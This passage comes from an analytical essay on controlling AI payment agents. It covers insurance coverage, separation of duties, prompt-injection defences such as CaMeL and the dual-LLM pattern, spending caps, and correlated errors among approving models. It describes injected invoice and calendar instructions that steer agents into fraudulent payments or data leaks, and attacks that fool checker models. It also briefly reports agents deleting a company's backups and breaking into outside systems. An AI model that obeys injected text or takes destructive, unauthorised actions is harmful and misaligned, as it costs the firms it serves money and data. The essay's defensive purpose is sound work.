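The exclusion for fraudulent instructions is a bigger threat. The insurer can argue that the wholesaler, acting through its agent, followed an instruction that proved to be fraudulent. In the vendor email case, this argument would have supported the wholesaler's claim for impersonation. The web page involves no impersonation, so the insurer can make the argument without that risk, and the loss could go uncovered under both clauses.

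Funds transfer fraud cover is unlikely to fill the gap, because the bank received the order from the wholesaler's real agent, using real credentials. The wholesaler could argue that the attacker was an imposter who spoke through the agent, but that goes well beyond the usual meaning of "imposter".

### Cyber policies and insurers' public statements

Cyber policies usually require unauthorised access, which is an obstacle in the web page example because the attacker never logs in. This type of policy may still seem a better fit for a hidden instruction, since prompt injection is a kind of attack on a computer system. A company could argue that the attacker gained unauthorised use of the system by controlling the agent. That argument would be easier under HSB's wording, which refers to fraudulent input and which the Illinois judge found did not require a breach of the wider network.

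Even if the attack meets the policy's definition, the policy may not replace the stolen money. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, lists what cyber insurance usually covers: ransom payments, business interruption, system recovery, investigations and legal costs. The wholesaler would also need a crime or payment fraud section.

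Insurers have mostly tried to sound reassuring. QBE told Reuters that its cyber cover still applies if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said it was developing new cover as new AI risks emerged, and an executive at MSIG USA said insurers would need to keep reviewing their wording. According to the broker Marsh, underwriters want to keep offering a product that covers such events. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs Armilla, is more cautious. He expects cyber policies to cover some losses caused by agents, but thinks cases are harder when there is no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. The wording of many cyber policies supports his view. QBE's assurance is also limited to "conventional" incidents, which may not include an agent using its own valid login to pay a criminal.

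Coalition's *How AI risk is covered* advertises "No AI exclusions, no surprises". In its example of prompt injection, an attacker steals customer data, and the page points to cover for breach response costs. Its payment fraud examples, which include a cloned voice and a deepfake video call, all involve a deceived human employee rather than an agent that sends money by itself. Chubb also discusses prompt injection through a chatbot that reveals customer information, and warns that policies differ on whether AI-generated output counts as an "instruction" under crime cover.

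None of these statements changes a policy. Coalition says its page is for discussion only and does not guarantee cover. Under the Insurance Services Office form, the policy is the whole agreement, and only an endorsement issued by the insurer can amend it. The wholesaler could ask for an endorsement stating that "you" includes software acting for the company and that a fraudulent instruction counts even if it does not appear to come from anyone. An insurer that agreed would probably want a low limit and a firm call-back rule in return.

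## Separation of duties and limits on an agent's access

A call-back rule is one of many controls that prevent one person from handling a payment alone. Accountants usually divide the work into four duties. Authorization is deciding that a payment should be made, custody is the power to move the money, recording is entering the payment in the books, and reconciliation is comparing the books with outside evidence, such as the bank statement. At the plumbing wholesaler, a purchasing manager could approve each invoice, a payments clerk release the money, a bookkeeper update the ledger, and someone from another department check the ledger against the bank statement every month.

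A person with only one of these duties may still be able to steal, but the theft will leave a mismatch in records that a colleague keeps. If the payments clerk sends $16,000 to her own account, the bank statement will show a payment that is missing from the ledger. If she also has a second duty, she can often hide the mismatch.

| Duties one person holds | How she steals | How she conceals it |
|---|---|---|
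| Authorization and custody | Approves a fictitious supplier's invoice and pays it | The payment has an approval, and the ledger matches the bank statement |
| Custody and recording | Sends money to her own account | Enters it in the ledger as a payment to a real supplier |
| Custody and reconciliation | Sends money to her own account | Marks the unexplained payment as checked |

The wholesaler's old bookkeeper set up the fictitious supplier and also approved its invoices, which helps explain why her scheme lasted four years.

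### Clark and Wilson's rules for computers

In a 1987 paper, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned this practice into rules for computer systems. Computer security research at the time mostly served the military and focused on who could read secret information. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about who can change information, and how. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records the three-day meeting security and auditing groups held that October in response to the paper.

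In the Clark and Wilson model, people can change important data, such as the ledger and the supplier list, only through approved programs, each of which must leave the data consistent. A payment program, for example, must reduce the bank balance and the amount owed to the supplier by the same sum. Other programs check that the data are valid, for instance by confirming that the ledger's entries add up to its balance.

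Each permission names a user, a program and the data that the user may use that program to change. The payments clerk might have permission to run the payment program on suppliers' accounts, but not the program that adds suppliers. Someone has to check that the full list of permissions keeps the duties separate. The system must confirm who each user is, and every program must write to a log that users can add to but not alter. Whoever certifies a program may not run it, because a programmer could otherwise approve a payment tool with a hidden flaw and then exploit it.

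The rule that matters most for AI agents is that a program taking in outside data, such as a supplier's invoice, must either convert every possible input into valid data or reject it. A conventional program can meet this standard by accepting only a number between 0 and 5,000. A language model that reads invoices cannot, because nobody can establish what it will do with every possible invoice. The wholesaler should therefore treat its agent as one of Clark and Wilson's users, not as an approved program. The agent can request a payment, but an ordinary program should check the request and update the books.

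Firms can separate duties without following Clark and Wilson's rules exactly. Nash and Poland, of a British security company, examined a widely used commercial product that protected financial transactions. Its policy was sensible and included separation of duties, but did not meet the rules. They also described dynamic separation, in which a person's permissions depend on what they have already done. A clerk might enter one payment and approve another, but could not do both for the same payment. This suits AI agents quite well, since a payment system can easily record which agent handled which invoice.

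### Fraud losses with and without controls

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has published studies of workplace fraud since 1996. *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, but a few very large frauds raised the average to $1,457,000. The typical fraud lasted twelve months before anyone detected it.

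ACFE asked which of eighteen controls each organisation had when the fraud occurred, and compared losses with and without each one. These are six of the comparisons:

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Months to detection with it | Months to detection without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 | 18 |
| Data monitoring and analysis | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 | 16 |
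| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 | 16 |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 | 12 |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 | 18 |
| External audit of financial statements | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 | 15 |

Separation of duties is not among the eighteen, so the evidence for it is indirect. The examiners named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in a third of cases, and the override of existing controls in another 19%. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone, $125,000 when two people colluded and $324,000 when three or more did. This is consistent with divided duties limiting how much a lone thief can take. But big thefts may also need more people, or senior staff, who steal more, may find accomplices more easily.

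The comparisons in the table do not prove that the controls reduced losses, although ACFE at one point writes as if they did. A code of conduct is associated with a 50% lower median loss, the same as surprise audits, but it is hard to believe that a written code works as well as an unannounced inspection. More likely, companies without a code tend to be badly run in other ways. The thief's position could also explain some of the difference. Owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees, and an executive who is stealing has good reason not to introduce management review.

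A less obvious problem is that the sample includes only discovered frauds. Suppose five companies monitor their payments and suffer one fraud each, of $10,000, $20,000, $60,000, $150,000 and $300,000. Five similar companies without monitoring suffer frauds of the same sizes but never notice the two smallest. The median known loss is $60,000 with monitoring and $150,000 without it, even though monitoring did not reduce any of the losses. The survey could also understate the value of controls, because it leaves out the frauds they prevent.

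Each examiner described only the largest case they had investigated in the period, and only if the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who was responsible. So the sample over-represents large, solved frauds. I still expect several of these controls to help, because it is easy to see how they would catch a thief. But an insurer that cut its premium by 49% for job rotation, to match the difference in median losses, would probably be discounting too much.

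### Mandatory leave and job rotation

Some frauds need regular attention. The wholesaler's bookkeeper might have to intercept a query about her fictitious supplier, or move money between accounts before a colleague notices a gap. Mandatory leave interrupts this work because the company makes her take, say, two consecutive weeks off, suspends her access and has someone else do her whole job. Job rotation interrupts it for longer by moving her to another post.

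Refusal to take vacations is one of the warning signs that ACFE associates with the largest and longest frauds. The median loss in those cases was at least $250,000 and the median duration at least eighteen months. But only 27% of the victim organisations had a job rotation or mandatory vacation policy. Among those with fewer than 100 employees, the figure was 8%, presumably because a small firm often has nobody else who can do the job.

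An employer can temporarily give an AI agent's work to a substitute, as it would when an employee goes on holiday. The choice of substitute matters more than it does with people, because a fresh copy of the same model, with the same instructions and saved notes, will probably repeat the original's mistakes. If an attacker has planted a false instruction in those notes, the copy will read that too. The employer would do better to use a different model or a person, and to withhold the old agent's notes.

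The original agent does not have to stop working. Each month, the wholesaler could give a model other than the agent's a sample of 200 of the roughly 2,000 invoices the agent had processed, and have a person examine every disagreement. This would be good at finding persistent problems, such as a supplier whose invoices the agent always approves. It would be much worse at finding a single fraudulent payment, because a random sample of that size has only a 10% chance of including any particular invoice.

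Rotating duties can leave an agent, like a person, with credentials from its previous role. An agent that moves from maintaining the supplier list to releasing payments, for example, may still be able to do both. The company should cancel the old access before granting new access.

### Three abilities that one agent should not combine

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, popularised a rule for agents that resembles separation of duties. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent look up the private data and send it out. This kind of theft is much harder if the agent lacks any one of the three.

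The wholesaler's agent could easily have all three, since it has each supplier's prices, reads invoices from strangers and sends emails. One remedy is to divide the work among several agents. One could read invoices without access to the price list. Another could use the price list but receive only invoice numbers and amounts. A third could write to suppliers without having read the invoices or the price list.

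The trifecta is about data theft. A payments department needs a stricter rule, which is that an agent that reads outsiders' messages should not also choose who gets paid. An agent that reads untrusted invoices and can send money to any account is dangerous even if it has no private data, because a fraudulent invoice could lead it to pay a thief.

### Two ways to separate reading from acting

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to enforce this kind of separation, all of which limit what the agent can do. They consider general-purpose agents built on current language models unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building narrower agents whose safety does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

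One of the six is called plan-then-execute. At the wholesaler, it would work like this:

1. A manager asks the agent to pay the invoices due this week.
2. Before opening any invoice, the agent writes a fixed list of actions: read each invoice, look up the supplier's account in the supplier list, send the amount due and update the ledger.
3. Ordinary software carries out the list in order and refuses any other action.

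If an invoice contains a hidden order to email the customer list to a stranger, the agent will not do so, because sending email is not in the plan. The invoice can still affect the details of planned actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can change what the email says but not who receives it. Similarly, a doctored invoice could inflate the amount the wholesaler pays.

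This makes the agent less flexible. If an invoice shows that half the valves are on back order, a bookkeeper would hold the payment, but the agent can do so only if its plan already covers that problem.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, goes further by using two language models. The privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A conventional program, the orchestrator, passes values between them:

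1. The privileged model asks for the total on invoice 17, to be stored under the name AMOUNT.
2. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns 4,200.
3. The orchestrator checks that this is a number and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model requests a payment of AMOUNT to the account in the supplier list.
5. The orchestrator replaces AMOUNT with 4,200 and sends the request to the bank.

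The design resembles a mailroom where one clerk opens letters and copies a few figures onto a form, and another makes payments without seeing the letters. A hidden instruction to pay a stranger reaches only the model that cannot make payments. But the privileged model, which makes the decisions, also misses any helpful explanation in the same text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks cannot be divided this way, and that the privileged model may struggle to write a correct plan.

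A hijacked quarantined model can also return a false answer. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent of this type that drafts a reply to a message. The injected text makes the quarantined model copy private notes into the draft. The agent then sends the draft, leaking the notes even though every action was in the plan.

A system called CaMeL tries to close this gap by attaching labels to each value and checking them against a policy before using a tool, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). The wholesaler's policy could block payment to any account number that came from an invoice, while still accepting an amount from one. Labels can still miss some leaks, according to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. If the agent acts differently depending on whether a secret is 1 or 0, an outsider who sees what it did can work out the secret without receiving any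 labelled data.

### How the designs performed in later tests

On AgentDojo, a common set of test tasks, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and still completed much of the work. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, suspected that the tasks were too easy to plan. They found that only 6 of the 97 required the agent to change its plan along the way, so they wrote 60 new tasks that all did. On these, GPT-4o with no defence completed 53% of tasks when nobody attacked it, and 38% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed none of the tasks.

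That zero looks worse than it is, because every task required something that CaMeL's fixed plans cannot do. An agent that does nothing is also bound to be secure. Paying a routine invoice is closer to the AgentDojo tasks, one of which asks the agent to pay a bill from a file, while disputed invoices and partial deliveries are more like the new tasks. A wholesaler could let a restricted agent handle the routine payments and send the rest to a person.

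A more flexible defence called DRIFT completed 30% of the new tasks with GPT-4o and let through under 1% of attacks. *AgentDyn* shares three authors with DRIFT, so this comparison deserves some caution. Li and colleagues also concede that their attacks were fairly weak against the latest models.

Planning ahead is even harder for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for many possible screens. The plans averaged about forty branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add actions but could still steer the agent onto a harmful branch, for instance with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. If the wholesaler's plan is to pay immediately when a supplier's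 website shows an invoice as overdue, a fraudster can trigger the payment just by displaying the word "overdue".

Dividing work among several agents also creates new points of failure. In tests reported in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), protecting each agent separately with CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still worked all exploited handovers of data between agents, and extending the protection across those handovers stopped them. A payments clerk can make a similar mistake by trusting an account number because a colleague forwarded it, when the colleague only copied it from an email.

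### Credentials, spending caps and payment mandates

These designs still depend on what the bank and the accounting software let an agent do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent never have more access than the person it works for, and preferably much less. A token that allowed changes only to the test system might have saved PocketOS's database.

The wholesaler should give each agent its own identity, with a credential that covers only its duty. The payment agent's credential might expire after an hour and allow payments only to accounts already on the supplier list. Suppliers would be added under a different identity that is never used for payments. The wholesaler should also keep other credentials where the agents cannot read them, since narrow access offers little protection if an agent can find a manager's password.

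Spending caps limit the damage if these measures fail, but a cap on each payment does not limit the total. Suppose the wholesaler caps each payment at $5,000 and a fraudster who has taken control of the agent wants $200,000. The agent can send forty payments of $5,000, which takes less than seven minutes at ten seconds each. A human clerk would find such an order very strange and would take much longer to carry it out.

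A cap on total daily payments helps, but it must leave room for busy days. If the wholesaler's 24,000 invoices a year average $1,000, it pays out about $96,000 on a normal working day and might need a cap of $150,000. Limits on payments to new accounts can be much lower, because the company rarely needs to pay someone new.

| Rules in force, each added to the ones above | Most the fraudster could take in a five-day week |
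|---|---|
| $5,000 per payment | Everything in the account |
| $150,000 a day in total | $750,000 |
| $10,000 a week to any one new account | $10,000 for each account the fraudster controls, up to $750,000 |
| Two new accounts a week | $20,000 |

Under all four rules, stealing $200,000 would take ten weeks and twenty bank accounts, and the monthly reconciliation would probably reveal the theft before then. A loss of $20,000 is below the wholesaler's $25,000 deductible, so the insurer would pay nothing.

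A change to an existing supplier's bank details must count as a new account, or a fraudster will use such a change to avoid the caps. An account should remain "new" until someone has confirmed it by telephone, because a fraudster can wait out a time limit. The caps must also apply to all copies of the agent together. The bank or payment system should enforce them, because a fraudster who has manipulated the agent may also get it to ignore a cap that exists only in its instructions.

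A signed payment mandate is more specific than a cap. A manager uses a private cryptographic key to sign a short digital statement, such as "pay this valve maker up to $4,200 for invoice 17 by Friday". The agent presents this mandate to the payment system, which checks the signature and refuses any payment outside the mandate's terms. The agent cannot alter the mandate, because any change makes the signature invalid. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses such mandates for shopping. A customer can sign for a particular basket of goods or, if they will not be present for the purchase, sign in advance the conditions it must meet.

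A mandate protects the company only as far as its terms are specific. Permission to pay any supplier up to $5,000 only caps spending, while signing a separate mandate for each of 24,000 invoices would take up much of a manager's time. The manager may also sign for a fraudulent invoice. Mandates would still be useful in an insurance claim because they record what the company authorised before each payment, and an insurer that covered payments outside an agent's written authority would need that kind of evidence.

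### Controls that are practical only with software

A company can start a fresh copy of an AI agent for each invoice and delete it afterwards, which it can't do with a human bookkeeper. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a version of this in which a separate model examines each file and returns only a yes or no. A malicious file may cause a wrong answer about itself, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the next file. However, a fresh copy has no memory of earlier invoices, so it will not notice a duplicate unless a conventional program checks for one.

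A company can also keep a log of everything an agent reads and does, which would be intrusive and impractical with a clerk. Investigators can then rerun the agent from a point in the log, as Anthropic did after its models broke into other companies' systems. The log is reliable only if the agent cannot change it, a restriction Clark and Wilson placed on users. PocketOS's agent, which deleted the company's backups, might also have been able to delete a log stored with them.

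An agent's permissions can also be more exact than a clerk's. A clerk who goes to the filing cabinet for one invoice can read all the others, but a program can show an agent a single invoice, hide the bank details and withdraw access when the payment is complete.

Small firms may gain the most from dividing duties among agents. In ACFE's data, organisations with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median loss of any size group, $126,000, and were less likely than larger ones to have any of the eighteen controls. A business with three office staff can hardly divide four duties among them, but it could use separate agents to maintain the supplier list, propose payments and update the ledger. Reconciliation may not need a language model, since a conventional program can match most ledger entries to a bank statement.

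Whoever administers the agents can change their instructions and permissions, so a dishonest administrator, or an attacker with the administrator's password, could control all the duties at once. Clark and Wilson's rule that people may not run programs they have certified applies here. The administrator should have no power to make payments, and changes to the agents' permissions should need a second person's approval.

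## Dual control, and a second approval given by a model

Dual control requires two people to approve or perform the same part of a task, while separation of duties gives them different parts. A bank might give each of two employees half of the vault's combination, so that neither can open it alone. *Other Assets and Liabilities* (2018), a checklist for examiners from the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, covers whether opening and closing the vault requires dual control. A company might require two signatures on a large payment. In a call-back to a supplier, the second party is someone outside the company.

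The FDIC's *DSC Risk Management Manual of Examination Policies* (2004) gives two reasons for involving a second person. One person's work helps prove that the other's is accurate, and the possibility of fraud "diminishes considerably".

A vault under dual control can't be opened by one employee alone. A second signature on a payment is a weaker control because the signer can approve the payment without checking it. It helps only if the second person can recognise a bad payment, examines the evidence independently, and would have to be deceived or bribed separately. The last two conditions can fail even when the staff are honest. If the three employees who approved Mississippi Silicon's transfers all relied on the same fake emails, the hackers needed only one deception to get all three approvals.

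### How a second signature becomes routine

A manager who has signed 500 good invoices in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. People who have to approve too many requests stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The most detailed recent evidence comes from programming rather than payments. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

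Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after fifty or more requests. Hasty testers probably work through more requests, which may explain part of the decline. Fatigue can hardly explain the early refusal rate, which was already very low. Automation bias, the tendency to accept something because a machine proposed it, may be part of the reason. The study cannot show how much it contributed, because it did not test how people respond to the same command from a human colleague.

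In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That proves little on its own, because most of the requests are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work. They may often reject a plan because they prefer a different one rather than because they have spotted an error, but they do seem to read plans. To avoid the requests, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

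Anthropic used this study to justify replacing human approval with an automated check that it sells as part of its product. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a bad command could not hurt them or their employer. An accountant whose job is to check payments might do much better. A company that relies on a manager to catch 95% of bad payments should still test whether the manager does.

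### What shared misses do to the arithmetic

Suppose each of two approvers misses a bad payment with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². At p = 0.05, adding the second approver reduces the miss rate from 5% to 0.25%.

Approvers who tend to miss the same payments do worse. Let r be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one approver's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same payments. When the first approver has missed a bad payment, the second misses it too with probability p + r(1 − p). Multiplying this by p gives the chance that both miss it:

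P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and r = 0.6, this is 0.0025 + 0.0285, or 0.031. If the first approver misses a bad payment, the second has a 62% chance of missing it too, instead of 5%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 bad payments, of which the first approver alone would miss 50.

| Correlation r | Bad payments that both miss | Share of the first approver's misses that the second catches |
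|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 17 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 31 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 45 | 10% |
| 1 | 50 | 0% |

The share in the last column equals (1 − r)(1 − p), so when p is small, the value of the second approval depends almost entirely on r.

Two approvers rarely have the same miss rate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates:

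P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

A less accurate approver can therefore be the better choice. Suppose the wholesaler's payment agent misses 5% of bad payments. If a second approver also misses 5%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the agent's, the two together will miss 3.1% of bad payments. If the second approver misses 15% but the correlation is only 0.1, they will miss 1.5%. But an approver that misses nearly every bad payment adds almost no protection, whatever the correlation.

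### Whether models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, used multiple-choice questions. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 33% and 13%. Pairs from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different developers.

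That 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The formula's r is how often they fail together, so using 60% for r would be a mistake. An approver that can only say yes or no to a bad payment can give only one wrong answer, so two approvers that both fail will always agree.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more models' mistakes overlap than would be expected by chance, given the models' accuracy. The study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes.

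The researchers also had nine models mark other models' written answers without access to the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen series, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a more accurate model from Meta as 67% correct. A second approver with this bias would be most lenient towards errors it would have made itself.

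These models are now old, but newer ones still seem to have the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, close to the 0.6 in the worked example, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adjusting for how hard each pair was for smaller models barely changed the correlation among the strong models.

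The correlation between those strong models and smaller open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, was only 0.07. The smaller models were right about 66% of the time. By the formula, a second strong judge would catch about 40% of a strong judge's errors, while one of the smaller judges would catch about 55%. But a judge that is wrong a third of the time would also dispute about a third of the correct decisions, which in payments would mean holding up many real invoices.

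#### Whether a different developer helps

The evidence gives a company little reason to expect models from two developers to fail independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence followed from another, in 1,000 items that a hundred people had also labelled. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and about 0.39 between models from different developers. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers, and one of them was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

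Together, the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people are roughly twice as independent, though the estimate treats the human annotators as interchangeable. Many items were ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be a reading that most people did not choose. A second test with clearer answers still gave a correlation of 0.44.

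Gorbett and colleagues examined fifteen open-weight models by reading their internal activity for signs that they accepted a claim. Pairing models from different families, rather than the same family, reduced the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the same models. This share depends partly on each model's own error rate, which a change of developer may not improve.

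#### Three or more approvers

Adding a third model makes joint failures harder to predict, because the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all three miss the same bad payment. Suppose approvers A and B each miss half of all bad payments, independently of each other. Approver C can fail in either of two ways that leave every pair with a correlation of zero. If C misses a payment exactly when A and B both catch it or both miss it, all three miss a quarter of the bad payments together. If C misses a payment exactly when only one of A and B misses it, they never all miss the same one.

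Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in real models. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while estimates from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted slightly more than 2%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number and an incorrect answer key could produce the same pattern. Even so, a company with three model approvers should measure how often all three fail together rather than estimate it from pairs.

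### When one text misleads both models

All of these experiments measured accidental errors. A fraudster looks for payments that both approvers will wrongly approve, so a low correlation between the approvers' errors in ordinary tests may not hold when someone attacks the system.

*SIEVE* (2025) proposes a defence in which a second stage reviews an agent's proposed actions, and reports a case where that stage approved an action planted by an attacker. A user asked an agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". An attacker had replaced the event's description with an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider, and the agent took this as the user's wish. The second stage approved the action because the event matched the user's request and nobody had an authenticated copy of the original description. All nineteen attacks that got past the defence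 followed the same pattern.

A better model might not have helped, because the checker had no evidence that the description was false. The wholesaler would have the same problem if one agent read an invoice with a fraudulent account number and a second agent confirmed that the payment matched the invoice. The second approver needs different evidence, such as the supplier list or the original purchase order. A call-back to the number on file works because it also provides evidence that doesn't come from the invoice.

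An attacker might also try to manipulate the model that checks the agent's actions. *ActGuard* (2026) tested this by adding an instruction aimed at the checker to each malicious text. The extra instruction caused no systematic decline in security across three checking models, probably because the checker received the suspicious text clearly marked as material to inspect, separately from its own rules. This is encouraging, but a determined fraudster could try many other wordings.

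A text that fools one model often fools others. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 2,679 successful attacks from a public contest and re-ran them on the other models. The 44 attacks that had fooled the most resistant model worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had fooled one of the weakest models never worked on the most resistant one. The models acted as agents in these tests, not as checkers, and newer versions have since replaced most of them.

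A weaker model used as the second approver may notice accidental errors that a stronger one overlooks. But if the pattern holds for checkers, the weaker model is unlikely to stop an attack that has already fooled the stronger one. To guard against fraud, the wholesaler would want a checker at least as resistant to attack as its payment agent.

### Four possible second approvers

The cheapest second approver is another copy of the payment agent's model, but it will probably repeat the original's mistakes. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can replace human reviewers of software, but it acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to write, and it recommends specialised models for security checks. A second copy may still catch random errors, particularly if it has different instructions and sees different records.

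The closest evidence on the other kinds of automated approver comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested them on proposed agent actions instead of exam questions. The test included 560 actions that an approver should block, such as deleting a live database. Claude Haiku 4.5 let 59 of them through and referred another 17 to a human. If nobody is available to handle those referrals, it fails to stop 76. The table uses Yang's counts to show how many would remain after each second approver.

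| Second approver | Left if misses were independent | Actually left | Share of Haiku's misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, from the same developer | 8 | 35 | 54% |
| GPT-5.5, from a different developer | 7 | 31 | 59% |
| 174 fixed rules | 11 | 14 | 82% |

Switching to a model from another developer helped only slightly, and Yang found no clear advantage for a model from a third developer either. The fixed rules missed more actions on their own than GPT-5.5 did, but they worked much better with Haiku because they missed different actions than Haiku did. The rules search the text of an action for forbidden patterns, so a persuasive argument has no effect on them.

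However, these rules had an advantage because their developers had added some of them after seeing which test cases got through. The rules missed 53% of a separate set of 87 actions in areas they were not written for, such as cloud systems. Adding rules for cloud systems lowered the rules' overall miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three models had let through. A company that tested only the rules would have seen an improvement, although the combined system was no safer. Nobody in these tests was trying to get around the rules, and a fraudster who knew them could write an action that matched none.

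Fixed rules work better for payments than for general computer work, because a bad payment often breaks a simple condition, for instance by exceeding the amount on the purchase order. But such rules won't catch a genuine supplier's bill for valves it never delivered.

A second approver can also do harm by refusing good payments. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compared a larger and a smaller checking model with the same instructions. For an agent that handled workplace messages, the larger model let through 91% of legitimate work and the smaller one 67%. For an agent doing office tasks, the larger model stopped 97% of attacks and the smaller one 54%. If a checker wrongly held only 2% of the wholesaler's 24,000 invoices a year, someone would have to review 480 of them and would probably get used to releasing them.

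A human is the second approver least like a model, but that difference alone doesn't make the second approval effective. In the study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automated check failed to block 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those (5%). The testers' misses were nearly independent of the automated check's, with a correlation of about 0.09, but adding a human would have helped little because the testers missed nearly all the dangerous commands.

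Human approvers would probably be more useful if they saw fewer requests and had more information about each one. The wholesaler could apply fixed rules to every payment, have a model from another developer compare the invoice with the purchase order, and send a manager only payments to new accounts or above $10,000. The manager should see the supplier's history and the call-back record, but not the agent's recommendation before deciding. Hiding it is a precaution against automation bias, which nobody has tested in this setting.

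The wholesaler can test whether any such arrangement works by planting doctored invoices, much as the study planted dangerous commands, and stopping payment on any that pass. If it planted 400, an approver that misses 5% would let about 20 through. A second approver with the same miss rate would let through about one of those 20 if the two approvers' misses were independent, and about twelve if the misses had a correlation of 0.6. An insurer that offers a lower premium for dual control could ask how many got past both approvers, because an application form that lists two approvals doesn't show whether they tend to miss the same invoices.

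## What makes a bond deter, and who could post one for an AI agent

Separation of duties and dual control make a bad payment harder to carry out. A bond may discourage someone from attempting one, but "bond" can mean either of two arrangements, which discourage it in different ways.

A stake is the worker's own money. Suppose the wholesaler's payments clerk deposits $50,000 on her first day and gets it back when she leaves, unless the company catches her stealing. Getting caught would then cost her $50,000 more than it would without the stake. A fidelity bond costs the clerk nothing, and it could even make theft more likely by making the wholesaler less careful.

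Fidelity bonds can still deter theft indirectly. Screening like that Penniman described presumably keeps some likely thieves out of the job. After a theft, an employer may prefer to avoid embarrassment, but an insurer that has paid $500,000 has a strong reason to pursue the thief and little reason to oppose prosecution. The clerk may also struggle to find another job handling money, because a standard crime policy won't cover her once her new employer knows what she did. All of this affects the clerk because she has savings and a career to lose and a criminal record to avoid.

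### The condition for honesty

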